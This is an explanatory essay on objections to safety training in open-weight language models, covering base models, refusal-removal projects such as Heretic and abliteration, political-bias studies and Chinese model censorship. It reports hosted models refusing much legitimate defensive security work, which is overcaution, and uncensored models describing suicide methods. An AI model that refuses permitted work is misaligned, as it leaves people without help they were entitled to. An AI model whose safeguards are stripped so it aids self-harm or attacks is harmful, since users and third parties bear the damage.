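# Objections to Safety Training on Open Language Models, and the Case for Access to Base Models

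## Base models, safety training and open weights

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. Some companies keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to them. Others publish the model itself, a very large file of numbers that anyone can download and run. Before publishing a model, most of these companies train it to answer questions and refuse certain requests. Some users of downloadable models object to the refusals. A second, overlapping group wants the model as it was before this training. The case for keeping the refusals rests largely on default behaviour, meaning what a model does for a user who has changed nothing and given no special instructions. All of these positions depend on which stage of a model's development the refusals come from.

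### How a model learns to refuse

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and computer code. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers who use these systems, describes the procedure. The training program hides the rest of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After the words "The study found that", it might give 8 percent to "participants", 6 percent to "women" and smaller shares to thousands of others. The program then compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make it up, so that it would give that token a slightly higher probability. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token. To generate text, the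 software picks a token using the model's probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

This stage produces a base model, a language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant. It continues text, reproducing the patterns of its training data indiscriminately, including misinformation and abuse. It also treats an instruction as text to continue. Barolo ran the base and finished versions of a small Mistral model on the same instruction, and only the finished version responded to it as a question.

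Post-training covers everything after that, including training to follow instructions, to reason and to refuse. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of instructions paired with good answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, learned from roughly 13,000 demonstrations written by human annotators. Datasets have since grown. *Instella* (2025), which documents a small open model from the chipmaker AMD, reports 2.3 million instruction-response pairs. The result of this training is an instruction-tuned model, which answers requests and may or may not refuse some.

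Developers next collect comparisons, because good examples do not teach the model which of two passable answers is better. Annotators rank several responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model's probabilities toward responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization, a simpler method, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

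Safety training is the part of post-training meant to make a model refuse, or handle carefully, requests that the developer judges harmful. Often it has no separate stage. *Instella*'s final stage trains on preferences for helpful, accurate and safe answers together. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes a Slovene model whose chat-training stage included 459 safety examples, while a single question-answering dataset in the previous stage held 10,825 training examples. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a longer sequence of four stages. Its reinforcement learning stage produced most of the gains in reasoning and instruction following, and most of the change in safety test results. Refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones increased in the alignment stages that followed.

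Because of this mixing, someone who asks for "the same assistant without the safety training" may be asking for a model that never existed. A few teams publish checkpoints, which are saved copies of the parameters, from intermediate stages of training. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares base models with their post-trained versions, could follow two OLMo models and an Apertus model stage by stage because their developers had released a checkpoint after each one. Even these checkpoints may not isolate the safety training, since each is saved at the end of a stage and the safety material may be spread over several stages.

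The labels on published models don't reliably show whether a model has had safety training. In a guide for the European Open Source AI Index, Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) use "instruct model" for a model that follows instructions and "chat model" for one that has also learned to reject harmful topics, but they note that people use the two names interchangeably and advise checking case by case. According to *TuCo* (2025), a study of how much fine-tuning contributes to individual responses, the makers of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma used safety data in fine-tuning, while Mistral and Vicuna were fine-tuned only to follow instructions.

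### One request, three models

Suppose a novelist wants a monologue in which a murderer explains himself to a detective. The request is harmless, but it resembles material that a developer might not want a model to produce. The outputs quoted below are invented for illustration.

Suppose a novelist gives a base model the prompt "Write a monologue for my crime novel in which the killer tells the detective why he drowned his brother." Sentences like this appear on writing forums and in lists of exercises, so the model may continue with more instructions, such as "It should run to about 500 words and make the reader pity him. Post your entry below by Friday." The model hasn't refused the request, but it has continued the prompt instead of writing the monologue. A novelist who knows how base models work types the start of the scene: a chapter heading, a few lines about the interview room, and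 the killer's first words, "You want to know about the boat, Inspector." The most likely continuation is then the rest of the speech, such as "He taught me to swim off that boat. People leave that out." The model may keep this up for a page, or it may switch to another character's voice or an author's afterword.

A safety-trained model treats the sentence as a request. If it was trained to refuse only the right requests, it writes the monologue for the novelist. If it has learned to associate any killing with refusal, it may reply, "I can't write content that justifies violence, but I could help with a scene in which your detective comforts the family." Writers also complain of a partial response, in which the killer speaks but breaks down in the second sentence and regrets everything.

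The community calls an instruction-tuned model "uncensored" if it was trained without refusals or had its refusals removed. Such a model writes the speech straight away: "I held him under for as long as it takes to say the Lord's Prayer. I know, because I said it." On this request it has no advantage over a safety-trained model that correctly distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The two behave differently when a user asks for something dangerous, or when the safety-trained model refuses a harmless request, which researchers call over-refusal and have tried to measure.

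### What changes when the weights are public

A model's weights are its parameters, which *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI* (Young, 2026) describes as the encoded knowledge that the model learned during training. Open weights are published parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped build the OLMo models, reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. It contrasts both kinds of release with models such as Claude and GPT, which customers can reach only through the company's own interface.

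On a hosted service, a refusal can come from the model's weights as a result of training, from the system prompt, or from separate software that blocks the exchange before the model's answer reaches the user. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. *TuCo* reproduces one for Llama 2 and Vicuna that rules out "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, gives Anthropic as an example of a company that screens queries to its models for hacking and biological weapons risks and can close a customer's account.

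Downloading a model's weights removes most of the safeguards that surround a hosted model. The person who runs the model writes the system prompt, no company filters what goes in or out, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Only the effects of training remain, and the user can change those by training the weights further. Because an open model has to rely on safety training alone, the argument over open models concentrates heavily on it.

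Avoiding refusals is only one reason to want a model's weights. Companies can run an open model on their own infrastructure, so their data never leaves their servers, as a researcher named Nagle told MIT Sloan. A novelist with an unpublished manuscript might want the same privacy. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists auditing, modification, security and control over implementation among the attractions, and attributes a significant share of the growth in adoption to cost. A hosted model's refusals can also hinder defensive work. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* gives the example of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, which OpenAI models broke into in July 2026. Its staff first turned to hosted Claude models to help investigate, but those models refused a large part of the work.

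Some licences formally limit this freedom. DeepSeek publishes its models under the MIT licence and Alibaba publishes Qwen under Apache 2.0, both of which are permissive. But Meta's Llama licence comes with an acceptable-use policy, and other developers charge or restrict large commercial users. Lambert says the courts have not tested many of these terms.

### Two demands

People who complain about safety training want either an instruction-tuned model that doesn't refuse requests or the base model, with no training after pretraining. Both they and their critics tend to confuse the two demands.

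Publishing the base model does not satisfy the first group, because most people cannot easily use one as an assistant. They would have to write half the scene themselves, like the novelist above, or put several worked examples of questions and answers before every request, and the output would still drift off topic. In principle, they could do the post-training themselves. Blankvoort and Dingemanse think the barrier is low, saying that a few million instructions are typically enough and that the training needs only slightly more processing power than running the model. Barolo describes updating billions of parameters as still computationally intensive, which seems more accurate for a large model. Either way, it is a job for an enthusiast or a company. A released base model helps ordinary users only after someone else has built an assistant from it and shared it.

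The reverse substitution fails too. Fine-tuning typically changes all of a model's parameters and with them its probabilities for every kind of text, so an assistant that never refuses is still an assistant. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) observes that instruction tuning alters a model's linguistic profile, and someone who wants the range of the original text, for fiction or for research, does not get it back when the refusals go. (The same study warns that recent base models may themselves have trained on other models' output, so "untouched" is a relative term.)

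Some of the confusion comes from the word "base", which in everyday use means whatever a model's developers started from. The European index lists Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had already gone through post-training, as the base of Nvidia's Llama Nemotron. A demand for "access to the base" can mean access to such a starting point or to a model with no post-training, depending on who is asking.

### From AI Dungeon to the first open chat models

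The dispute began before ChatGPT, over a filter rather than safety training. In the game AI Dungeon, which the Utah startup Latitude launched in December 2019, players typed what their character did and a language model wrote what happened next. From July 2020 the game used GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only as a hosted service. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that in April 2021 OpenAI's monitoring found players generating stories of sexual encounters involving children, and that OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude's later account, AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, differs on one point, saying that Latitude noticed such stories early in 2021 and approached OpenAI.

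Both accounts agree that the remedy went badly. Latitude had to use OpenAI's filters, which did not allow the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games, or write its own in a hurry, and it chose to write its own. Mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" set off a warning. An automatic system banned some players by mistake. Staff read private stories that the filter had flagged, and even players who accepted that Latitude should police published stories objected to this. Latitude admitted that some players had not written the offending passages. The game had produced them because of unsafe text in Latitude's fine-tuning data and in OpenAI's base model. The company stopped the manual reading in August 2021. AI Dungeon no longer moderates unpublished single-player stories, apart from a narrow block on what the model may generate, aimed at the sexual exploitation of children.

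By then an alternative to OpenAI's service existed. EleutherAI had started in July 2020 as a Discord server for volunteers who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. It released GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and the larger GPT-NeoX-20B early in 2022. EleutherAI gave its reasons, which had little to do with storytelling, in *Why release a large language model*. The post argued that important safety research needs access to the model itself, and that withholding the technology was futile because OpenAI's paper had already shown how simple such a model was to build. It also said the group would not release a model of unprecedented size, because no one could know what it might do.

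Storytellers still used the releases. NovelAI, a writing service that some AI Dungeon players moved to, ran a model named Sigurd, which was GPT-J with further training on novels and short stories, according to its hosting company, CoreWeave. Users wanted Sigurd to continue prose, so it didn't have to follow instructions. In 2021, the demands for open weights and for base models hardly differed, because an open model was nearly always a base model or something close to one.

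Meta released LLaMA, a family of base models, on 24 February 2023, and within weeks other groups were turning it into assistants. The quick way was to train it on ChatGPT's answers. LMSYS's *Vicuna* describes fine-tuning LLaMA on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted to a sharing site, and The Decoder's *Vicuna* puts their number at about 70,000. Some of the answers were refusals, and a model that learns to predict ChatGPT's answers also learns its refusals and their stock phrases. Vicuna could therefore refuse requests even though *TuCo* classes it among the models with no safety data. Copying may not be the whole explanation, since the page for one early community version, *Vicuna 7B without "ethics" filtering*, attributes some deliberate filtering to the original team.

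Users of these models therefore encountered OpenAI's refusals on their own computers, in software OpenAI had not made. In his 2023 essay *Uncensored Models*, the objectors' best-known statement, Hartford called for "uncensored instruct-tuned AI models" when anyone could already download base models.

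## The argument that users should control the models they run

Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, published *Uncensored Models* in May 2023 because people kept asking how he had made his models, and most of the essay explains this. He spends about a page defending the models, for four reasons. Three are cultural differences, blocked legitimate uses and the freedom to add one's own values to a model. The fourth is ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." Hartford writes that his toaster, car, lighter and knife all do what he wants, and he sees no reason why an AI model on his computer should "get to decide for itself" when to answer. He closes by telling readers that they are responsible for what they do with the models' output, just as they are for what they do with a knife, a car or a lighter.

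Hartford calls it "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous and controversial questions, and he accepts that spreading instructions for bombs is not a worthy goal. "I do not oppose alignment," he said later in 2023, in an interview for 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds 'Uncensored' AI*, by which he meant the refusals and opinions that a model acquires in training. He thought alignment should be left to whoever runs a service, "not baked into the instruction model".

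This concession is bigger than it may look, because if some answers are harmful enough to withhold from the public, the case for uncensored models depends on a difference between a public service and a private computer. One clear difference is that a company is accountable for the public chatbot it runs, while at home the user is the only operator, though the same answer may be just as dangerous there.

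### Weidmann's version

Three years later Philipp Emanuel Weidmann made a more political version of the argument. Weidmann, a German software developer who died in November 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *German AI Researcher Found Dead* (2026), had written Heretic, a program that removes refusals from open models. In an interview for NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, he compared an AI model to a search engine and said criminals use models for the same reason everyone else does, because they are "tools". He objected to a "very small set of entities", meaning the big AI companies, deciding what is acceptable. He also warned that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever".

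In November 2026, Weidmann told the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker that removing a model's safety training, which Weidmann called "censorship", "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing more. His remarks appeared in Transformer's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

Neither man set his case out formally, but the part they share has roughly these premises:

1. People may decide what software does on computers they own.
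2. A language model is a tool, as a knife, a car or a search engine is.
3. The person who uses a tool answers for what they do with it, and its maker does not.
4. When a company trains refusals into a model, it takes a decision about the user's own computer away from the user.

The conclusion is that people may run models that don't refuse. Some objectors also say that developers should supply such models, but that claim needs a further argument.

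Few people would dispute the first premise as a starting point, though software makers already make exceptions to it. Adobe, for example, built a system into Photoshop that stops customers from copying banknotes on their own computers. Most of the disagreement is over whether a model is like other tools and what happens when someone other than the owner gets hurt.

### Is a language model a tool?

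An early criticism of the comparison came from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Hartford, in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, explains that he asked it for a reply because his human opponents had tended towards "shrill demagoguery". GPT-4 produced five objections:

- People could use uncensored models to spread misinformation, incite violence or harass others.
- If every group deserves its own model, extremist groups will have theirs too.
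- A compliant answer can still be wrong or harmful.
- The comparison with a toaster fails, because AI can affect a whole society and therefore needs some form of accountability.
- Filtering a dataset cannot settle an ethical question.

Hartford's own short answer was that both sides had some validity, "but my argument is stronger and, of course, correct". He then asked GPT-4 for a counter-rebuttal, and it wrote that people can misuse cars, yet society lets them drive and punishes those who break the rules. GPT-4 wrote for whichever side Hartford requested, so neither text carries any authority, but the points deserve an answer.

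The toaster is the easiest of Hartford's examples to attack, but he also named cars and knives, which kill people. Cars support his argument less than the counter-rebuttal suggests, because drivers have to pass a test, carry insurance and display a plate that identifies them. Someone who takes the comparison seriously might end up proposing licences for language models. Knives support his argument better, because almost any adult can buy one without explaining why. But people consult language models largely for information they don't already have, which a knife doesn't provide.

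Weidmann's comparison to a search engine is closer, but a search engine finds pages that other people wrote and leaves the user to work out whether they apply. A model writes an answer to fit the user's case and takes follow-up questions, which is more like what a consultant does. Consultants can turn down work, and nobody thinks that paying a chemist obliges the chemist to help make something dangerous.

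Hartford could reply that the chemist is judging the client in front of him, whereas a model's refusals come from a company that chose the training examples months earlier and knew nothing about the person asking. That reply seems fair, but it also means that "decide for itself" is the wrong description of a refusal, since the developer made the decision. Describing refusals this way makes the complaint stronger and almost the same as Weidmann's complaint that a few companies decide for everyone.

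Persuasion causes more trouble for the analogy, because a knife can't encourage its user. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, told NPR that he worried less about the information models provide than about their encouragement. He said some models without refusals have a "bubbly persona" and praise a user's plan to build a bomb, and he imagined the effect on someone with no other social contact. This is an impression from watching the models, not a measurement. Ordinary chatbots may have the same fault, since parents in the same report accuse them of encouraging children to harm themselves.

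Removing refusals doesn't make a model neutral either. A 404 Media reporter asked two of Hartford's models why some races have lower IQs. WizardLM-7B-Uncensored replied that there was "some evidence" for the claim, while Dolphin, a later model, rejected it as having no valid evidence. When asked about rounding up Jews in the United States, Dolphin first explained what was wrong with the question and gave some ideas only after the reporter pressed. Hartford had written that he did not want a model "arguing with me", but Dolphin argued with the reporter. These are single exchanges with small models from 2023, but they show that a model can keep opinions and ways of responding from its training that its user never chose, which the term "answering machine" leaves out.

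A model that writes code can reasonably be called a tool, but comparing it to a kitchen knife understates its reach. Someone with a knife has to be near the victim, while someone with a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) can attack many computers at once from anywhere. Transformer reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that it could develop exploits for known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. Some people who share altered models advertise them for offensive hacking. Defenders want the same abilities, though. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails have legitimate uses in cybersecurity research and in catching bad actors. Security testers already use attack software lawfully, with permission from the target's owner. The same rule would be reasonable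 for language models used this way, but it does not depend on who owns the attacking computer.

### What ownership covers

Hartford doesn't claim that owning a model gives users a right to harm people with it, just as owning a knife gives no one a right to stab people. He and his critics disagree mainly about timing, since he would hold people responsible after they have done something wrong, while safety training is meant to stop some of them beforehand. GPT-4's counter-rebuttal supported his position, recommending education and law enforcement over limits on the technology.

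Punishment after the fact works fairly well when the authorities can find the culprit and the damage is limited. Local models make the culprit harder to find because the developer can't see what anyone asks, although knife makers can't see how their products are used either. The size of the damage is the more serious problem. NPR mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. The claim may be a boast, and even if it is true, the model may have added nothing to what a search would have found. But if a model did give real help with such an attack, punishing the attacker would do little to repair the harm. The third premise is therefore much more convincing for small harms than for very large ones.

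Sometimes the person at risk is the user. When 404 Media's reporter asked Dolphin about suicide, it gave a warning and a helpline number, then described methods when the reporter insisted. On a strict view of ownership, this is the owner's business. That view is defensible for an adult who has thought about suicide for a long time, but much harder to defend for someone in a crisis that would have passed. The user may also be someone other than the owner, such as a child using a family computer or a customer of an app that runs on the model. In the case of the app, Hartford's position is that the operator is a service provider and should set the rules.

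Much use affects nobody but the user, such as writing a violent scene or asking an embarrassing question in private, and the ownership argument is hard to answer in these cases. Nobody knows what share of use they make up, because the developer has no record of them.

Ownership is also a better defence of altering a copy than of handing it out. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes Abliteration, a Palo Alto start-up that promotes its products as AI that "doesn't say no" and made its latest one from GLM-5.3. A company that supplies strangers can't rely on the "my computer" argument, because the computers and the purposes are other people's. It would need a different argument, perhaps from free speech or from the benefits to its customers. If it also runs the model for them as a popular web service, it is offering the kind of product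 that Hartford thought should have refusals. Even Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped lay the scientific basis for removing refusals, told Transformer "I honestly feel a bit torn" about whether Hugging Face should allow such models.

### Unrestricted models for the powerful

Weidmann's warning about power applies regardless of who owns the computer. He assumed that AI gives its users power and that some people will have unrestricted AI whether or not everyone else does. Both assumptions are plausible. A company that trains a model can make whatever assistant it likes from the base version. The state can have its own versions too, since Hunter told NPR that law enforcement may use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks. Hosted models refused to help with Hugging Face's defensive work, which shows how restrictions can hinder the users subject to them.

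It is less clear that refusals are the reason the public is behind. The most capable models are closed, and the International AI Safety Report, which NPR cites, puts open models less than a year behind them. Security researchers told NPR that companies using closed models to find and patch flaws may still have an advantage over attackers using open ones. Removing an open model's refusals does not make it as capable as a stronger closed model, or provide the data centre needed to run thousands of copies. Weidmann's reasoning therefore supports publishing capable weights more directly than it supports removing refusals from them.

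A lead would last "forever" only if those who had it could stop others from catching up, and a gap of less than a year suggests that they had not managed this by 2026. Wider access also carries a risk, since it reaches people who want to attack their neighbours as well as people who want to hold governments to account. The argument is most persuasive against restrictions that exempt the powerful by design, such as a law that let agencies and large companies keep unrestricted models and banned everyone else from having them.

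Weidmann's last post on GitHub, the code-sharing site, makes his position less clear. According to Free Press Journal, he warned on 28 November 2026 that AI could gradually become the lens through which people see the world, and called shaping that lens independently "nothing less than the fight for humanity in you". This is hard to reconcile with "That's it." If AI models are going to shape how people see the world, they are not much like knives or answering machines. Removing refusals gives the user control over whether the model answers but leaves most of what shapes the answer unchanged, which weakens the possible reply that a model is a mere tool once its user controls it.

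### Does a right to alter a model oblige anyone to supply one?

Legal theorists say that a person has a liberty to do something when they have no duty not to do it, and a claim when someone else owes them a duty. The ownership argument supports a person's liberty to change a model they have downloaded. It does not follow that Meta or Alibaba owes them a version without refusals. A driver may be free to remove a car's speed limiter, but the manufacturer can still decline to sell the car without one. Developers can also make the ownership argument, since they train their models on computers they own or rent.

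Hartford mostly stays within these limits. He addressed his call for uncensored models to the open-source community, and he made several himself, including Dolphin. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the computing behind Dolphin, according to 404 Media. His remark that alignment should not be "baked into" instruction-tuned models goes beyond these limits, because it criticises how developers train their own products. Owning a laptop doesn't justify that criticism, so he would have to rely on one of his other reasons, such as the need for an unrestricted model to which others can add their own values.

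A possible duty in between is not to obstruct people who alter their copies. Some researchers are trying to make guardrails harder to remove, and hosting sites could take altered models down. NPR reports that Weidmann was preparing for takedowns so that Heretic would stay available. Farmers have a similar dispute with tractor makers, since the freedom to repair a tractor is worth little if the manufacturer has locked its software. The argument for this duty is weaker when users have alternatives. Several companies publish open weights, so a user who dislikes one developer's restrictions can download another developer's model. Switching does not help if all the models have the same restrictions, however, and in 2023 Hartford thought this was nearly the case, because most of the open assistants he knew had learned their restrictions from ChatGPT.

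## The argument over whose values are trained in

Hartford objected both to open assistants' refusals and to the outlook they had learned from ChatGPT. He described that outlook as following American popular culture and American law, with "a liberal and progressive political bias". He wrote that there are other countries, and factions within each country, so Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims all "deserve their model".

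Hartford's remedy was "composable alignment". Someone publishes an instruction-tuned model with the refusals and slanted answers removed, and each community then trains its own values into a copy. A Muslim association, for example, could publish an assistant that answers questions about interest on loans as its scholars would. He believed the starting model had to be unaligned, because otherwise every community would build on OpenAI's choices.

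The proposal depends on two testable claims. The first is that post-training gives models a particular group's outlook, and the second is that removing refusals and slanted answers leaves a model with no outlook of its own.

### Comparing models with opinion polls

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early test of the first claim in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, four of them base models, 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans. For each question, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the options with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

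They scored the match by numbering the options in order and calculating how far they would have to shift the model's probability to reproduce the group's answers. This is the Wasserstein distance (WD). With N options, the largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score for a question is 1 − WD/(N − 1). For example, if a whole group picks the first of four options, the score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, when the model puts all its probability on the second option, and 0 when it puts it all on the fourth. The table gives average scores for davinci, an OpenAI base model, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had post-trained using human feedback.

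| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model, davinci, was closest to moderates and matched liberals and conservatives about equally well. The post-trained model was closest to liberals and to people with high incomes, but OpenAI built it on a newer base model, so post-training may not explain all of the difference. It was also further than davinci from every group in the table, including liberals, because it usually put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option. For example, it approved of Joe Biden more than 99 percent of the time, which exaggerates Democrats' views. AI21's post-trained model looked much like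 the base models, so post-training doesn't always cause this kind of shift.

These results support Hartford's complaint about politics more than they support his remedy. The models refused few of the survey questions, and some refused only 1 or 2 percent. The political lean was in the answers they gave, so removing refusals would not have removed it. The study also measured post-training as a whole, so it can't show how much of the shift came from safety training.

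### Whether the pattern has held

The finding has held up, at least in direction. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) used the same kind of measure on six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57 to 63 percent of 1,540 Pew questions. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) put 89 political statements to 11 models in 30 wordings. The measurements were often unstable, but instruction-tuned models generally leaned further left than base models.

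The lean also appears in tests with free-form answers, which suggests that it isn't only a product of multiple-choice questions that force a model to take sides. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used role-play and found a significant left lean in seven of eight models. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the exception, with a slight right lean that was not statistically significant. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) looked at which arguments eight models mention, put first and develop at length. All eight, including Grok 4, came out economically left and socially libertarian, though some only narrowly.

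A model's political lean depends heavily on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel added a sentence to 500 of the most partisan questions, in which the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77 percent to 14–43 percent. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93 percent. When the user gave no identity, the models predicted three times out of four that the user wanted the Democratic answer, apparently because they treated a list of survey questions as coming from an academic.

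A model's measured political leaning also depends on the kind of question it is asked. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire for Swiss parliamentary candidates, and all of them came out centre-left. Chinese and Western models did not differ measurably. Barmettler then gave leading models the official booklets for 48 Swiss referendums and asked them to vote. On the questionnaire, these models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, whether they were progressive or conservative.

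Hartford was therefore right about which way most models lean, but a "progressive" model may give conservative answers to a conservative and centrist answers on actual legislation. There is less evidence here about his claim that the models carry American culture. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) cites earlier work that found models gave Western answers to surveys even in Russian, Chinese or Turkish. That fits his complaint, though "Western" covers much more than the United States.

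### The base model has a slant too

Much of the political lean may come from pretraining rather than from the ChatGPT data that Hartford blamed. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified samples of the text used to train several open models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every pretraining collection, by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1. In the two post-training datasets, both for OLMo 3, the ratios were 6.3 and 4.5 to 1, although under 3 percent of those documents were political. The OLMo 3 base model already leaned the same way as the finished version on eight policy issues, but more weakly. The study used language models to classify the documents, and they mislabelled many left-leaning articles as neutral, so the true imbalance may be larger.

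*MillStone* (2025), by contrast, summarises a 2024 study by Rozado as showing that base models are relatively unbiased and fine-tuned ones lean left. But base models answer questionnaires poorly, so a score near the centre may just be noise. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), one OLMo base model answered "no" to all 1,222 questions.

Lerner and Yvon avoided this problem by measuring how well models predict the texts of different parties, a method that also works on base models. They compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On a ranking from 0 to 4, where 2 means even treatment, the manifestos of social democratic parties scored 3.0 to 3.3 and those of nationalist parties 0.4 to 0.8. Instruction tuning barely changed these scores. A text can be hard to predict for reasons other than disagreement, and conservative parties scored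 fairly well, so the result looks more like a preference for the mainstream than for the left.

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) shows how a base model's slant appears in practice, using one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The base version continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people" and a sentence about abortion access with "a right, not a privilege", taking up whichever partisan voice the opening words suggested. The post-trained version gave a balanced account on every political prompt. In this model at least, post-training made the output less partisan, and someone who removed its effects would get a model with many slants instead of one.

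The second claim behind composable alignment therefore looks wrong. Refusals are easy to find in a dataset because they use stock phrases. But Hartford also set out to delete "biased answers", and finding those requires someone to decide what an unbiased answer would be. A reader objected underneath his essay: "Wouldn't you just give it another (your) bias in some other direction?"

### Building a model for each community

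Communities could still build their own models even without a neutral starting point. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on right-leaning material erased or reversed a GPT model's left lean on the Political Compass, a popular online quiz. One of the datasets, which was about music, moved the model to the authoritarian right. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to change a model's politics, but it also means a community could do so by accident.

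*Digital Pantheon* (2026) comes close to composable alignment in practice. The project trained a separate add-on to one open model, Google's Gemma 3, for each of several political parties, using the party's manifesto. According to the paper, training on examples alone is not enough, because the model goes back to neutral, encyclopedic answers under hostile questioning. The project added a stage that penalised neutral answers and rewarded "combative partisan rhetoric". So Hartford had a point that existing alignment gets in the way, but it can't be as large an obstacle as he thought.

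A model rewarded for combative rhetoric also becomes a partisan that many of the party's own voters would dislike. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) examines the related risk that a model trained to agree with a group will also side with its members in personal quarrels. It trained models on the views of Democrats or Republicans and showed them posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one case, chosen because the two models' answers differed so much, the Democratic model excused the writer. Somebody also has to decide how "the Christian model" should answer questions about divorce, since Christians disagree about it. Composable alignment moves that decision from OpenAI to whoever does the training, who is probably closer to the users but may not represent their views.

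### Censorship in Chinese models

Many people who defend safety training object to it when a government decides what the model must refuse. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, collect press reports on how this works in China. Rules from August 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". The regulator reportedly makes developers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

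This affects users elsewhere because many of the best open models are Chinese. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026.

CAISI has also measured the censorship. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that, on a set of politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers as American ones. CAISI found that a later model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The agency has a stake in the comparison. When NIST, its parent body, published the DeepSeek results, it quoted the commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates".

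Academic studies support this, though results vary between companies. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about foreign ones. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of DeepSeek's R1 model, also tested Alibaba's QwQ-32B on 10,030 sensitive prompts and counted only 13 clear refusals, most about the Tiananmen Square massacre. That count would miss answers that repeat the official line. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) records cases in which DeepSeek's hosted service returned an error message instead of an answer, which suggests that some of the censorship comes from a filter outside the model's weights, which people who download the model would not have.

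Perplexity, an American AI search company, tried to remove the remaining censorship in R1 in February 2025. It had people identify topics that the Chinese government censors, trained R1 further on questions and answers about them, and published the result as R1 1776, named after the year of American independence. Models derived from Chinese ones can also lose the censorship. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A second model, trained on the first one's output, answered that there was evidence.

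R1 1776 is probably the objectors' best example, since few people outside China would defend the refusals it was meant to remove. It also shows that "uncensoring" involves choosing values, because Perplexity had to decide which topics counted as censored and what a good answer would be. Those choices are easier to defend than choosing a right answer on abortion, because whether soldiers killed protesters in 1989 is a matter of fact. People in China have the most to gain from such a model but may find it hard to get, because China blocked Hugging Face in 2023.

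### The censor's toolkit

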